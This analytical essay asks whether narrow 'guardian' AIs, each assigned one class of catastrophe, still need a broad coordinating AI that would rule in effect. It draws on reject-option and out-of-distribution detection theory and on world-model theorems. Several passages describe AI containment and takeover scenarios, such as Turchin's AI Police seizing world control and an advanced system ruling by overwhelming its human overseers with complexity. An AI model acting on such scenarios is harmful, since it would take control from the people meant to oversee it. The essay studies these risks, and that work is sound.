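# Whether deciding who handles a new kind of threat requires a generally capable coordinating AI

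## Narrow guardian AIs and the argument that they need a ruler

Some researchers who study global catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or an AI that escapes control, have proposed using AI to prevent them. A protective system would watch for signs of danger and act on them faster than a government could. But a machine able to protect the world from everything would also be able to run it, and if its goals were slightly wrong, people might be unable to correct them.

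One way around this is to build several limited protectors instead of a single powerful one. Each would be a guardian, an AI system that works to prevent one class of catastrophe, and would have a mandate that defines which threats it may act on and what actions it may take. A pandemic guardian might analyse sewage samples and order vaccine production, but its mandate would not cover missiles. Dividing the work should make each system easier to control, since a system limited to virology has fewer ways to go wrong than a general one. It should also keep any one system, and whoever operates it, from holding power over everyone else.

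The objection is that something has to decide which guardian should deal with a new danger, and has to respond when none of them fits. The coordinator is whatever makes that decision, which might be an AI, a group of people, a fixed rule or a protocol among the guardians. If it has to understand everything and may command everyone, it is the same kind of single powerful protector that the narrow guardians were meant to replace.

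*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) makes a recent case for narrow systems. Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, sets out its plans and argues that a series of superhuman systems confined to particular domains would pose milder problems of alignment (making a system care enough about people not to harm them) and containment (keeping it secure and under control). The main example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that scored 85% on the case challenges published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20% at best. Suleyman is writing about useful products and doesn't discuss guardians. The diagnostic score is good evidence that a system can be very strong in one field, but Suleyman doesn't support the claim that such a system is also easier to contain.

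### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts advanced AIs by the role they would play. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then "pauses to await the next command". A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad and possibly very long-range objectives.

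*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, reports his view that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. The types differ much more in how people would keep control of them than in what they could eventually do. A genie with the standing order "prevent pandemics" would be hard to tell from a sovereign. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses "oracle" for systems that answer questions, perhaps at a superhuman level, without pursuing goals of their own, but adds that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions consist of text. A coordinator that only answered the question "whose threat is this?" would be an oracle, but guardians would act on its answers.

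Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives reasons to expect that an AGI that carries out bounded tasks for a user (a "genie") would be easier to make safe than one that acts autonomously (a "sovereign"). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system competent across many unrelated domains.) A genie can question its user before and during a task, and it need not be as powerful as possible. According to Arbital, questioning the user helps only if the machine recognises when a situation is ambiguous. A guardian could fail to recognise this when it faces a threat unlike anything in its training.

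Guardians themselves fit awkwardly into the scheme. They act without waiting for orders, so they are not genies. The reading-group guide points out that, on Bostrom's definition, even an AI that holds down an office job on its own would count as a sovereign. If so, a pandemic guardian is one too, and it would be no great discovery that a group of guardians includes a sovereign. The objection has force only if "sovereign" means an AI whose licence to act is open-ended in scope, covering any threat and not just one kind. (In politics the word means the holder of final authority, which could equally be a person or a parliament.)

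### One nanny for everything

Guardians are supposed to improve on the proposal for a single protector. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a "powerful yet limited" system to delay the Singularity, the point at which runaway technological progress passes beyond human understanding, until people have worked out how to make it go well. The nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would use worldwide surveillance, control a massive force of robots, and choose the actions it calculated would best serve an explicit list of goals.

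Goertzel's list of goals for the nanny includes strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against rapidly raising its own intelligence. The nanny would have to prevent technologies that threatened its other work, and avoid doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions. It would also have to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls arbitrary.

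Goertzel supports the nanny because he thinks nobody can halt technological progress, small groups can do more and more damage with less and less skill and money, and human monitoring cannot keep up. He compares the nanny to government, which he considers offensive but necessary in practice. He concedes that installing the nanny would require either someone to assert power unilaterally or the strongest states to cooperate much more closely than they do today.

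With a single AI nanny, there is no need to decide who handles a new threat, because the nanny handles them all. Critics asked how it would recognise a dangerous technology smarter than itself and stop it in time. Goertzel answered that it would already be far more intelligent than the people building the technology, like a clever person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This design relies entirely on general intelligence to cope with surprises, and it requires making the AI a sovereign, if only temporarily.

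Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to the idea in a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. According to Turchin, Denkenberger and Green in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), they argued that making the nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems that a self-improving AI poses. Goertzel's own list supports this. The machine has to predict what billions of people would think of a plan they have never heard of, so that it can avoid doing what most of them would oppose. It also has to correctly interpret the instruction to stay open to correction, and Goertzel admits that it might not.

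Goertzel had already answered a related objection, that a nanny AI would be *harder* to build than a self-improving AI whose goals stay friendly. He found this wholly implausible because a nanny largely avoids the hard problem of keeping goals fixed through radical self-modification. That seems right, but a nanny could avoid that problem and still share nearly all the others, as Muehlhauser and Salamon had claimed.

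### Protectors built from narrow AI

If general intelligence brings the control problem with it, one response is to use only narrow AI. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, a paper from around 2018, Turchin starts from what he calls a contradiction between the need for powerful AI to prevent other catastrophes and the need for safety, which requires that nobody build it. He proposes an "AI Police" whose strength comes from enormous quantities of data and the resources of a state, and very little from its intelligence. In this plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, knows that it has done so, and takes over the world. It sets up global surveillance of biological risks, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research, then bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along a safe path. Turchin calls this dangerous and possibly immoral, and says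 he is describing what a hypothetical rational actor would do, not recommending it.

Turchin's system has limited abilities, but its mandate covers nearly everything that could end civilisation, so it would rule the world as surely as Goertzel's nanny. Guardians are supposed to be narrow in both ability and mandate. The nearest thing to them in this literature is a "net of narrow AIs" that polices self-improving AIs and other dangerous entities, which Turchin and colleagues list as one of four levels of nanny. The simplest level is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. Another is an AI that relies on a vast store of knowledge and is built as an international project, and the most ambitious is Goertzel's nanny. The list does not cover how the members of the net would divide the work, or what would happen when two of them disagreed about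 whose work it was.

Turchin acknowledges that a world government that refuses more advanced AI may be unable to foresee future risks, while one that adopts it faces a new level of control problems. He also remarks that overcentralised systems often have a blind spot at their centre, and wonders whether a horizontal network could avoid it. He makes these points only briefly, in a paper about something else. The paper also assumes that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged, so that narrow systems would be the ones available. General-purpose language models have since made that assumption outdated, and anyone who wants narrow guardians now has to justify choosing them over general ones.

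Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offers a different reason to think that narrow parts might be enough. The blog post *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) discusses his approach, Comprehensive AI Services, which gets broad ability by combining many specialised services, none with goals beyond its own output. A translation service, for example, can be superhuman at translating and have no goal beyond finishing the next passage. People, with AI help, break large jobs into pieces they can check, and Drexler has proposals for matching each piece to a suitable service. According to a later commentary, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, he objects strongly to talk of "the AI" as if there had to be only one. Turchin and colleagues think such services could also supply the surveillance needed to stop a rogue AI, but they repeat the essayist Gwern's warning that tools tend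 to turn into agents because agents are more efficient. If Drexler is right, broad competence does not require a wide-ranging agent, and a coordinator might be just another service.

### When the crops fail

Suppose the world has four guardians, whose mandates cover human disease, cyberattack, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI training. Then staple crops fail on three continents. Nobody knows the cause, and irrigation software in some of the affected regions is behaving oddly.

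A plant disease would explain the dying crops, but the disease guardian covers only human diseases. The cyberattack guardian would handle sabotage of the irrigation controllers. If an AI trained in secret was behind the sabotage or helped design a fungus, the guardian against unauthorised training would be responsible for part of the problem. Or the irrigation software may be acting strangely only because the dying plants are causing soil sensor readings that its programmers never expected.

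So this could be a boundary-crossing threat, which falls partly within several mandates, or an orphan threat, which falls within none. Nobody can tell which when the first decisions are due. A wrong guess would do harm. Shutting down the irrigation network would cut off an intruder, but if the cause is a fungus, it would kill the fields that had survived.

### The argument in five premises

There seems to be no canonical statement of the argument that guardians need a ruler. Its parts turn up separately, in forum comments and in passing remarks like Turchin's. Put together, they come to this:

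1. Novelty. Some grave threats will fit no guardian's mandate, or will fit several.
2. Assignment. Something must decide who handles them. Doing this under time pressure, and judging how urgent each threat is, is triage.
3. Breadth. Deciding well takes a broad world model, that is, an internal model covering many domains that predicts how the environment changes in response to actions.
4. Residual authority. Where no guardian fits, the decider must be able to act or give orders. It must hold the right to decide whatever no mandate or rule has settled in advance.
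5. Sovereignty. A system with that understanding and that authority rules in practice.

Therefore, dividing protection among narrow guardians does not avoid a sovereign.

The breadth premise concerns how many domains the coordinator understands, not how deeply it understands each one. A coordinator that knew a little plant pathology and a little network security might cope with the crop failure while being unable to engineer a fungus or break into a network. Whether shallow knowledge of every domain is enough, and whether it is dangerous, are empirical questions.

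There is also a gap between the last three premises. The sovereignty premise applies only if one system has both breadth, which concerns what the decider has to know, and residual authority, which concerns what it may do.

The closest thing in print to the conclusion is a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Drexler on AI Risk*. The commenter had watched a talk in which, by their account, Drexler argued that powers with equally good AI services would deter one another from trying to dominate the world. The commenter doubts this, because one country might pull ahead through a secret advance in hardware, or every government might learn from its services that whoever struck first was certain to win. If only a few people had full access to the services, everyone else would be at their mercy. If most people had it, protective systems would have to be installed everywhere to stop anyone from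 using the services for mass destruction. At some point, the commenter argues, those systems would have to make decisions on their own, "or in other words AGI". The alternative to oligarchy may then be a singleton, a single power that dominates the world, which the services were supposed to prevent.

The commenter reaches the conclusion in a different way. In the story, protective systems exist because people are dangerous, and nobody has trouble identifying the kind of threat they face. The commenter also moves too quickly from deciding alone to general intelligence. Automated trading programs and self-driving cars make decisions without asking anyone, yet neither has general capability, meaning competence across many unrelated domains, including ones a system was never trained for. Protective systems would need general capability only if they had to recognise threats of every kind, and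 the commenter assumes this breadth premise without arguing for it.

Another LessWrong post, *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, comes near the assignment premise. It describes a speculative idea in which different organisations separately develop powerful AI guardians that monitor one another. The guardians are peers with the same job, and nobody divides threats between them. The hope is that their failures will not be perfectly correlated, so that a catastrophe would require more than half of them to go wrong together and hide it from the rest. When the guardians disagree, people decide at some point, but the post adds that a sufficiently advanced system might be better than people at framing the evidence, or might bury them in complexity. If that is right, a system could end up ruling without holding any authority, which would make the sovereignty premise harder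 to escape than its wording suggests.

### Where the replies part company

Few people would deny that new kinds of threats will arise, but designers could reduce the problem by defining each guardian's mandate by what it protects rather than by the cause of the harm. A guardian of the food supply would then be responsible for a crop failure whatever caused it. Fewer threats would fall outside every guardian's mandate, though some still might.

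One kind of reply is that the guardians can respond without anyone choosing among them. All four could investigate at once, each within its own mandate, while governments release grain reserves, which helps whatever the cause. Another kind is that the coordinator can be quite simple, without being generally capable, because the guardians hold the knowledge. It might ask each guardian how well the evidence matches its own kind of threat and compare the answers.

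Those who would deny an AI coordinator residual authority want it to report an orphan threat and then stop. People would decide what to do, or the rules would allow only a few emergency measures approved beforehand. This approach accepts that some orphan threats may do damage while people deliberate.

Some people reply to the sovereignty premise that authority that is brief, revocable and limited in its means is not rule, however much its holder knows. Others would have an AI with a broad world model give advice and a body without one give the orders. They can accept that a broad world model and residual authority are both needed, and deny only that one system must have both.

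The argument would trouble supporters of guardian AIs much less if the coordinator could be human. People already have general capability, and if a committee of them held the residual authority, the ruler would be human, which is what many supporters want. To trouble them, the argument needs a further claim that people would be too slow or too easily misled. *Superintelligence 15* observes that human oversight slows a machine more the more often it has to stop and ask. Checking in once a day might cause little delay, while getting a person to understand and approve every internal decision could make everything very slow. In the crop case, how fast people would need to act depends on the cause, which nobody has diagnosed yet. A fungus takes weeks to cross a continent, but an intruder in the irrigation network may need only minutes.

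## What triage of a new threat has to decide

Triage involves four decisions, which the assignment premise treats as one. In the crop failure, someone has to notice that something is wrong, determine whether the cause belongs to a class of threat that a guardian covers, choose who should act, and decide what happens if nobody fits. These decisions require different abilities, and the argument that guardians need a ruler often shifts between them.

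Noticing a new threat requires a good record of what is normal. A program that compared satellite images of wheat fields with images from earlier years could raise the alarm without identifying why the plants were dying. Classifying the threat is harder, because different causes may produce the same evidence and the threat may not fit any known category.

Choosing who acts can be as simple as looking up the threat's class in a table of mandates. It gets harder if the listed guardian is busy, if intruders have broken into it, or if its only remedy would do more harm than the threat. A coordinator then needs to know a good deal about the guardians, though not necessarily any more about the threat. Legislators could decide years ahead what happens when no guardian fits, without diagnosing any threat, by writing a rule that sends such cases to a named committee.

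A coordinator has to recognise when a threat fits no guardian, but it doesn't have to understand the threat to do so. A bank's fraud filter, for example, can flag a payment unlike any the customer has made before without identifying the reason for it. Recognising a threat also gives nobody the right to act on it, though it is easy to assume that a coordinator may deal with any threat that has no guardian.

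### Three kinds of novelty

Small changes to the crop story give three kinds of new threat. If malware nobody has seen before shuts off the irrigation pumps, it is a new instance of a known class, and the cyberattack guardian should deal with it. If an AI trained in secret wrote that malware and is still steering it, the threat is boundary-crossing, since the guardian against unauthorised training is responsible too, and removing the malware would leave the AI free to write more. If the cause is instead a natural fungus that attacks wheat, the threat is an orphan, because the disease guardian covers only human diseases.

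Plant pathologists might have studied that fungus for a century. It has no owner only because of where the designers drew the mandates. The malware might be technically unlike anything before it, yet it could still be clear whose job it is. Being unfamiliar and having no owner are separate properties, but they are conflated in the novelty premise.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes "known unknown" classes from "unknown unknown" classes. A known unknown has examples in the training data, marked as belonging to none of the classes of interest. An unknown unknown first appears when the system is in use. Designers could make wheat fungus a known unknown by training the coordinator on examples of it labelled as nobody's job. The fungus would still be an orphan, but the coordinator would recognise it as one. Orphans that nobody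 thought to label are harder to recognise.

### The option of declining

A coordinator that must always name a guardian will name one for the fungus too. Machine-learning researchers avoid this by giving a classifier a reject option, which lets it decline to answer and pass the case on. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types of rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as rejection where the right label is unclear, and novelty rejection as rejection where the classifier has had little or no training data.

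Orphan threats that nobody labelled call for novelty rejection. Boundary-crossing threats are only partly a matter of ambiguity, because more than one label can be correct. When an AI is steering malware, for example, the AI and malware labels both apply, and the best response may be to call two guardians. A classifier that can give only one label would have to reject the case or leave half of it unattended.

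The standard rule for when to decline comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, a classifier should reject a case when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 minus the penalty for rejecting, with the penalty for an error set at 1. Suppose the penalty is 100 for sending a threat to the wrong guardian and 5 for handing it up to someone else. If the coordinator's best guess has probability p of being right, assigning the case has an expected penalty of 100 × (1 − p), which is less than 5 only when p is above 95%.

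The coordinator does not need a precise value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only which side of the threshold p falls on matters, so 96% and 99% lead to the same decision. But errors near the threshold can change the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

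Suppose the coordinator is 97% sure that the crop failure is a cyberattack if it belongs to some known class, but there is a 5% chance that it belongs to none. The chance that "cyberattack" is right is then 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. The expected loss from assigning the case is about 8, so the coordinator should hand it up, even though 97% alone would have been high enough to assign it. In this example, it should hand the case up whenever the chance of an unknown class is above roughly 2%.

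Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a common way of rejecting unknown inputs can be arbitrarily bad. The method, Chow's rule, rejects a case when the classifier has low confidence in the known class it ranks highest. That confidence only compares the known classes, so it could be 97% whether the chance of "none of these" was 1% or 90%. Their optimal rule also uses how much more common such an input is among unknown cases than among known ones. It reduces to Chow's rule when accepting an unknown input carries no penalty.

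Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, reach a similar rule and show that it needs two separate scores, one for the risk of confusing known classes and one for novelty. They also offer a version for designers who don't know what share of cases will be unknown, who instead set a minimum rate for accepting known cases and a maximum rate for accepting unknown ones. This version doesn't require knowing the share, but it still depends on what unknown cases look like.

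A coordinator cannot get the 5% from examples of known threats. Counting how many past disasters fell outside every category people had prepared for would help a little, but only if future surprises arrived about as often as past ones. Even then, the coordinator could not use the count to tell whether the case in front of it was such a surprise.

Urgency increases the harm from handing a case up. If an intruder in the irrigation network needs only minutes to do damage, the harm from waiting for an answer might be 20 instead of 5. The confidence needed to act without handing up then drops to 80%, so the coordinator should send the same case, still at 92%, straight to the cyberattack guardian. But the coordinator may have to estimate the harm from waiting before it knows the cause of the threat.

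### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Research on open-set recognition tries to build classifiers that can detect when an input belongs to no class they know. *Managing the unknown* (2023) contrasts these with ordinary classifiers, which divide all possible inputs among the known classes. An open-set classifier draws a limit around each class and leaves the remaining space unassigned. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) measures the danger of setting these limits too wide as "open space risk", the proportion of the space assigned to a class that lies far from any training example. If the limits were too tight, a coordinator would never mistake a fungus for a cyberattack, but it would also escalate every new piece of malware.

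Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a system can learn to draw these limits from known examples alone. "Out-of-distribution" inputs come from outside the classes in the training data. "Detection" here means deciding whether an input belongs to a known class, which may happen long after an alarm has gone off.

In this setting, a case consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs and the share of the system's inputs that will be unknown. The algorithm trains only on labelled known inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of cases if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available classifier as training examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every case in the collection. The conditions also use the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the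 largest number of inputs that the set can split into known and unknown in every possible way.

| Cases to handle | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible case | At least two available classifiers disagree about which inputs are known | Not learnable |
| Any collection that allows every share of unknowns below 100% and includes a case where known and unknown inputs overlap | In that case, available classifiers can get arbitrarily close to zero error on the known inputs, and the same or other classifiers can do so on the unknown inputs | Not learnable |
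| Every case without overlap | For each input, some available classifier rejects it; the VC dimension is finite; the number of inputs that a classifier may accept has no upper limit | Not learnable |
| Every case without overlap, with fully connected neural networks or standard scores computed from them | Mistaking one known class for another costs no more than rejecting it | Learnable with some network architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
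| Cases with finitely many distributions of known inputs | The inputs lie in a bounded region | Learnable if and only if, for each of those distributions and any margin, one classifier comes within that margin of the lowest possible error on known inputs and on unknown inputs, whichever unknowns in the collection go with them |
| Cases where an even mix of known and unknown inputs has a density between fixed limits, 1/b and b, throughout the input space | The space has finite size; in each case some available classifier makes no errors; the classifiers have finite Natarajan dimension (a version of VC dimension for several classes) | Learnable |

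When known and unknown inputs overlap, the best guess can't be learned from known examples alone, because it depends on how common the unknowns are. For example, a hacked sensor and a sensor in soil under dying wheat can send identical readings. Whether to treat such a reading as an attack depends on how often each cause occurs, which can't be learned from examples of past attacks. In the last row of the table, known and unknown inputs together fill the whole space, so learning where the known inputs are also reveals where the unknown ones are.

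The result for neural networks does not apply directly to the triage example, because it assumes that confusing two known classes is no worse than rejecting a known input. In the example, sending a threat to the wrong guardian carries a penalty of 100, while escalating it carries a penalty of 5.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They find that suitable classifiers can learn to detect unknown inputs that stay at least some fixed distance from the known ones. For unknowns that closely resemble known inputs, they call the theory an open question. It was still open in the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which proves similar impossibility results for systems that only rank inputs from familiar to strange.

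Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set an easier test, in which the learner may take as many examples as each case requires. The learner still fails if the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs never overlap. One of their constructions also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. The correct classifier in that construction accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and no finite sample of known numbers is enough to identify the missing one.

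They also show that if a share α of inputs is unknown, no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. When α is 5%, that limit is 4.75%, hardly better than the 5% error rate of a system that treats every input as known.

The same paper shows that detection is learnable if unknown inputs keep a minimum distance from known ones and the designers know that distance in advance. The learner accepts any input within that distance of a known example and rejects the rest. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the known and unknown inputs do not overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly enough. Natural threats may often meet these conditions, but an attacker who knows how the coordinator works has a strong incentive to violate them, and could design sabotage to look like a drought.

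Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the trouble also arises outside worst cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most methods measure whether a classifier is unsure *which* known class an input belongs to, or whether the input is unusual for that classifier, when the question is whether the input belongs to any known class. In their tests, methods based on the classifier's uncertainty could barely tell photographs that correctly belong to several known classes from photographs of unknown classes, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A triage coordinator using such a method would therefore tend to confuse boundary-crossing threats with orphans.

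Adding an "anything else" class during training helps only partly. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but did not do the same for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, show that the usual tests can easily hide this weakness. Researchers often tune a detector on one set of unknown images and test it on other images from the same set. Lee and Kang tested detectors on sets the detectors had never seen. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, a simple detector with no tuning scored 80.8 out of 100. A detector tuned on past unknowns scored 94.5 on the usual test but only 74.7 on a new set. On the larger ImageNet benchmark, the same kind of tuning raised the score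 on new sets from 89.1 to 91.7, though the usual test gave 98.9. Anyone testing a coordinator should therefore hold back entire kinds of threat, since testing it on more examples of familiar kinds would overstate how well it handles new ones.

### What breadth would buy

These impossibility results apply to any algorithm that learns from known examples alone, however large it is or however broad its training data. A general coordinator, like a narrow system, would have no guarantee of spotting every orphan, so the results don't support the breadth premise that the coordinator must be general.

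For a single known class and finitely many inputs, Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, detection is learnable in every case without overlap only if the available classifiers include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. They take this to mean that a high-capacity model is necessary. Capacity here means flexibility in drawing boundaries, which doesn't require broad knowledge. A huge network trained only on irrigation logs could have high capacity without having learned anything about disease.

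They also suggest learning several known classes together rather than one at a time when overlap is unavoidable, because they conjecture that detection is then sometimes possible. If that is right, a coordinator trained on all four mandates might do better than four guardians that each judge only whether a threat falls under their own mandate. The coordinator would need to be familiar with four kinds of threat, which is much less than general capability.

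A system that has seen more finds fewer things unfamiliar. A coordinator that had read the literature on plant disease could recognise the wheat fungus without anyone having labelled it. Li and colleagues find that training on more data and more classes generally improves detection, but slowly. Even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, no method using the model's internal features could reduce the error on a hard benchmark to 5%. These results are for image models, and a system that can reason about what it sees may do better, but they suggest that broad training makes surprises rarer without eliminating them.

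The theorems also assume that a system must classify an input as it stands, whereas any real coordinator could look for more evidence. It could ask someone to put a dying leaf under a microscope, or to disconnect one irrigation controller and see whether its readings return to normal. Either test might separate causes that had looked identical, and a narrow coordinator could order it as easily as a broad one. Choosing a good test takes some knowledge of causes, which makes theorems about world models relevant, but the coordinator might get that knowledge by asking a plant pathologist.

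## Whether assigning threats well requires a broad world model

The strongest argument for the breadth premise is that choosing the right guardian may take knowledge of many domains at once. After a plant pathologist has identified the fungus, the coordinator still has to predict what each guardian would do and what would happen next.

### Choosing by consequences

In the earlier examples, sending a threat to the wrong guardian always carried a penalty of 100. In practice, the harm depends on which guardian acts and on the actual cause. Suppose the coordinator puts the chance of a fungus at 70% and the chance of an intruder at 30%. The cyberattack guardian would shut down the irrigation network, which does 10 units of harm if there is an intruder but 90 if there is a fungus, because the surviving fields dry out. Leaving the network on and treating the plants does 30 units of harm if there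 is a fungus and 80 if there is an intruder. The expected harm is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 90 = 66 for the shutdown and 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 for leaving the network on, so the coordinator should leave it on.

Now suppose the irrigation controllers share a network with the region's hydroelectric dams. An intruder could move on to the dams, which raises the harm from ignoring an intruder from 80 to 300. The expected harm of leaving the network on is now 111, so the coordinator should call the cyberattack guardian. The diagnosis is unchanged, with a fungus still more than twice as likely as an intruder. The assignment changed because the network connects to the dams, which a plant pathologist would have no reason to mention.

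Other facts could matter just as much, such as whether a rumour of sabotage would set off panic buying, or whether a neighbouring country would take the shutdown for a hostile act. The guardians can also interfere with each other. If the cyberattack guardian cuts off the intruder, the guardian against unauthorised training may lose its only means of tracing the AI behind the attack. With four guardians, a coordinator can call any of 15 combinations, or call none. For a new threat, no one has worked out the effects of each choice in advance. On this view, the coordinator has to predict them itself, using a model that covers all the domains involved.

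Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model need not capture everything about its environment. Zhu also distinguishes a world model from a policy, which selects actions. A table that lists a guardian for each threat is a policy. The breadth premise therefore implies that no policy can assign new threats well unless it is based on a broad world model. Researchers have been trying to prove general claims of this kind since the early days of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

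### Variety and good regulators

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, set out the law of requisite variety. A table can illustrate the law, with a row for each threat, a column for each response, and an outcome in every cell. Chance or an enemy picks the row, and a regulator sees the row and picks the column. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so any one response leads to a different outcome against each threat. With 12 threats and 4 responses, even the best regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 12 ÷ 4 = 3. To get the same good outcome every time, it needs as many responses as there are threats.

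Real responses are often less specific. Releasing grain reserves helps whether a fungus, a drought or a hacker ruined the harvest. Ashby allowed for this by letting an outcome appear up to k times in a column, which makes the minimum number of outcomes k times smaller. With k = 3, the four responses might be enough for all 12 threats.

The law applies to the guardians and the coordinator taken together. A coordinator that picks one of four guardians conveys only two bits of information, or two yes-or-no answers. The chosen guardian can then examine the threat and pick from thousands of responses, so the guardians can supply most of the variety. The law also doesn't restrict how a regulator finds the right response. It could use a printed list instead of reasoning like a scientist, provided the list had an entry for every threat.

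*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes a stronger claim, now known as the good regulator theorem. In the paper's setting, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and each state has a fixed probability. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which means they are as predictable as possible.

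A regulator is not optimal if it sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the outcome stays the same. The simplest optimal regulator has one response for each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

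The main criticism is that this is a very weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objects that if making a model means working out a system's structure from information about it, the claim in the original paper's title is false. The proof assumes the regulator knows the system's exact state, so it has nothing to work out. By the theorem's standard, a coordinator that already knew the cause of every threat and looked up the guardian in a list would contain a model. The theorem also defines success as predictable outcomes, which is odd for triage, because a coordinator that let every crop failure end in famine would meet that definition.

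Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these "unnecessarily complex". According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), their theorem also relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version with fewer assumptions, in which an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. But the beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones to the same regulator.

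Wentworth also offers a repair that is more relevant to a coordinator. The regulator receives information and must choose what to store before it learns which problem it has to solve. It stores as little as it can while still being able to make the best possible decision later. If the possible problems are varied enough that any difference in what the regulator should believe would matter to at least one of them, then what it stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states.

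A coordinator that monitors sensors for months before anyone knows what the next crisis will be is in roughly this position. But the problems it might face determine which states it has to track. If it only has to choose among four guardians, it can discard any information that would never affect that choice.

### What long goals reveal

A more recent theorem comes closer to the breadth premise. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to pursue a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however it was built or trained.

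The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees exactly which one it is in. In each state the agent chooses an action, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of these transition probabilities with limited error.

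Someone else gives the agent its goals. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of n simple goals to achieve in order, where n is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault".

The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

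Theorem 1 holds for any n above 1. If p is the true probability of some transition, the agent's choices reveal an estimate of it whose error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of goals (n) | True probability (p) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
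| 2,221 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

An agent that can handle goals with 11 steps might estimate a 50% chance as anything from 26% to 74%. If it can handle 101 steps, its estimate has to be within about 7 percentage points. Long goals matter more than a high success rate. An agent with a failure rate of 90% would have to meet the same limit if it could handle goals with 901 steps.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When the true probability is 0.001, the error limit at depth 101 is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as several times more likely than it is. The possible error shrinks to the size of the probability only at a depth of about 2,200. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with any failure rate above zero, or with a limit on the depth of its goals, may never have to learn some unlikely transitions. For a guardian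 system, these could be the transitions that matter most, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance that shutting down an irrigation network brings down the power grid.

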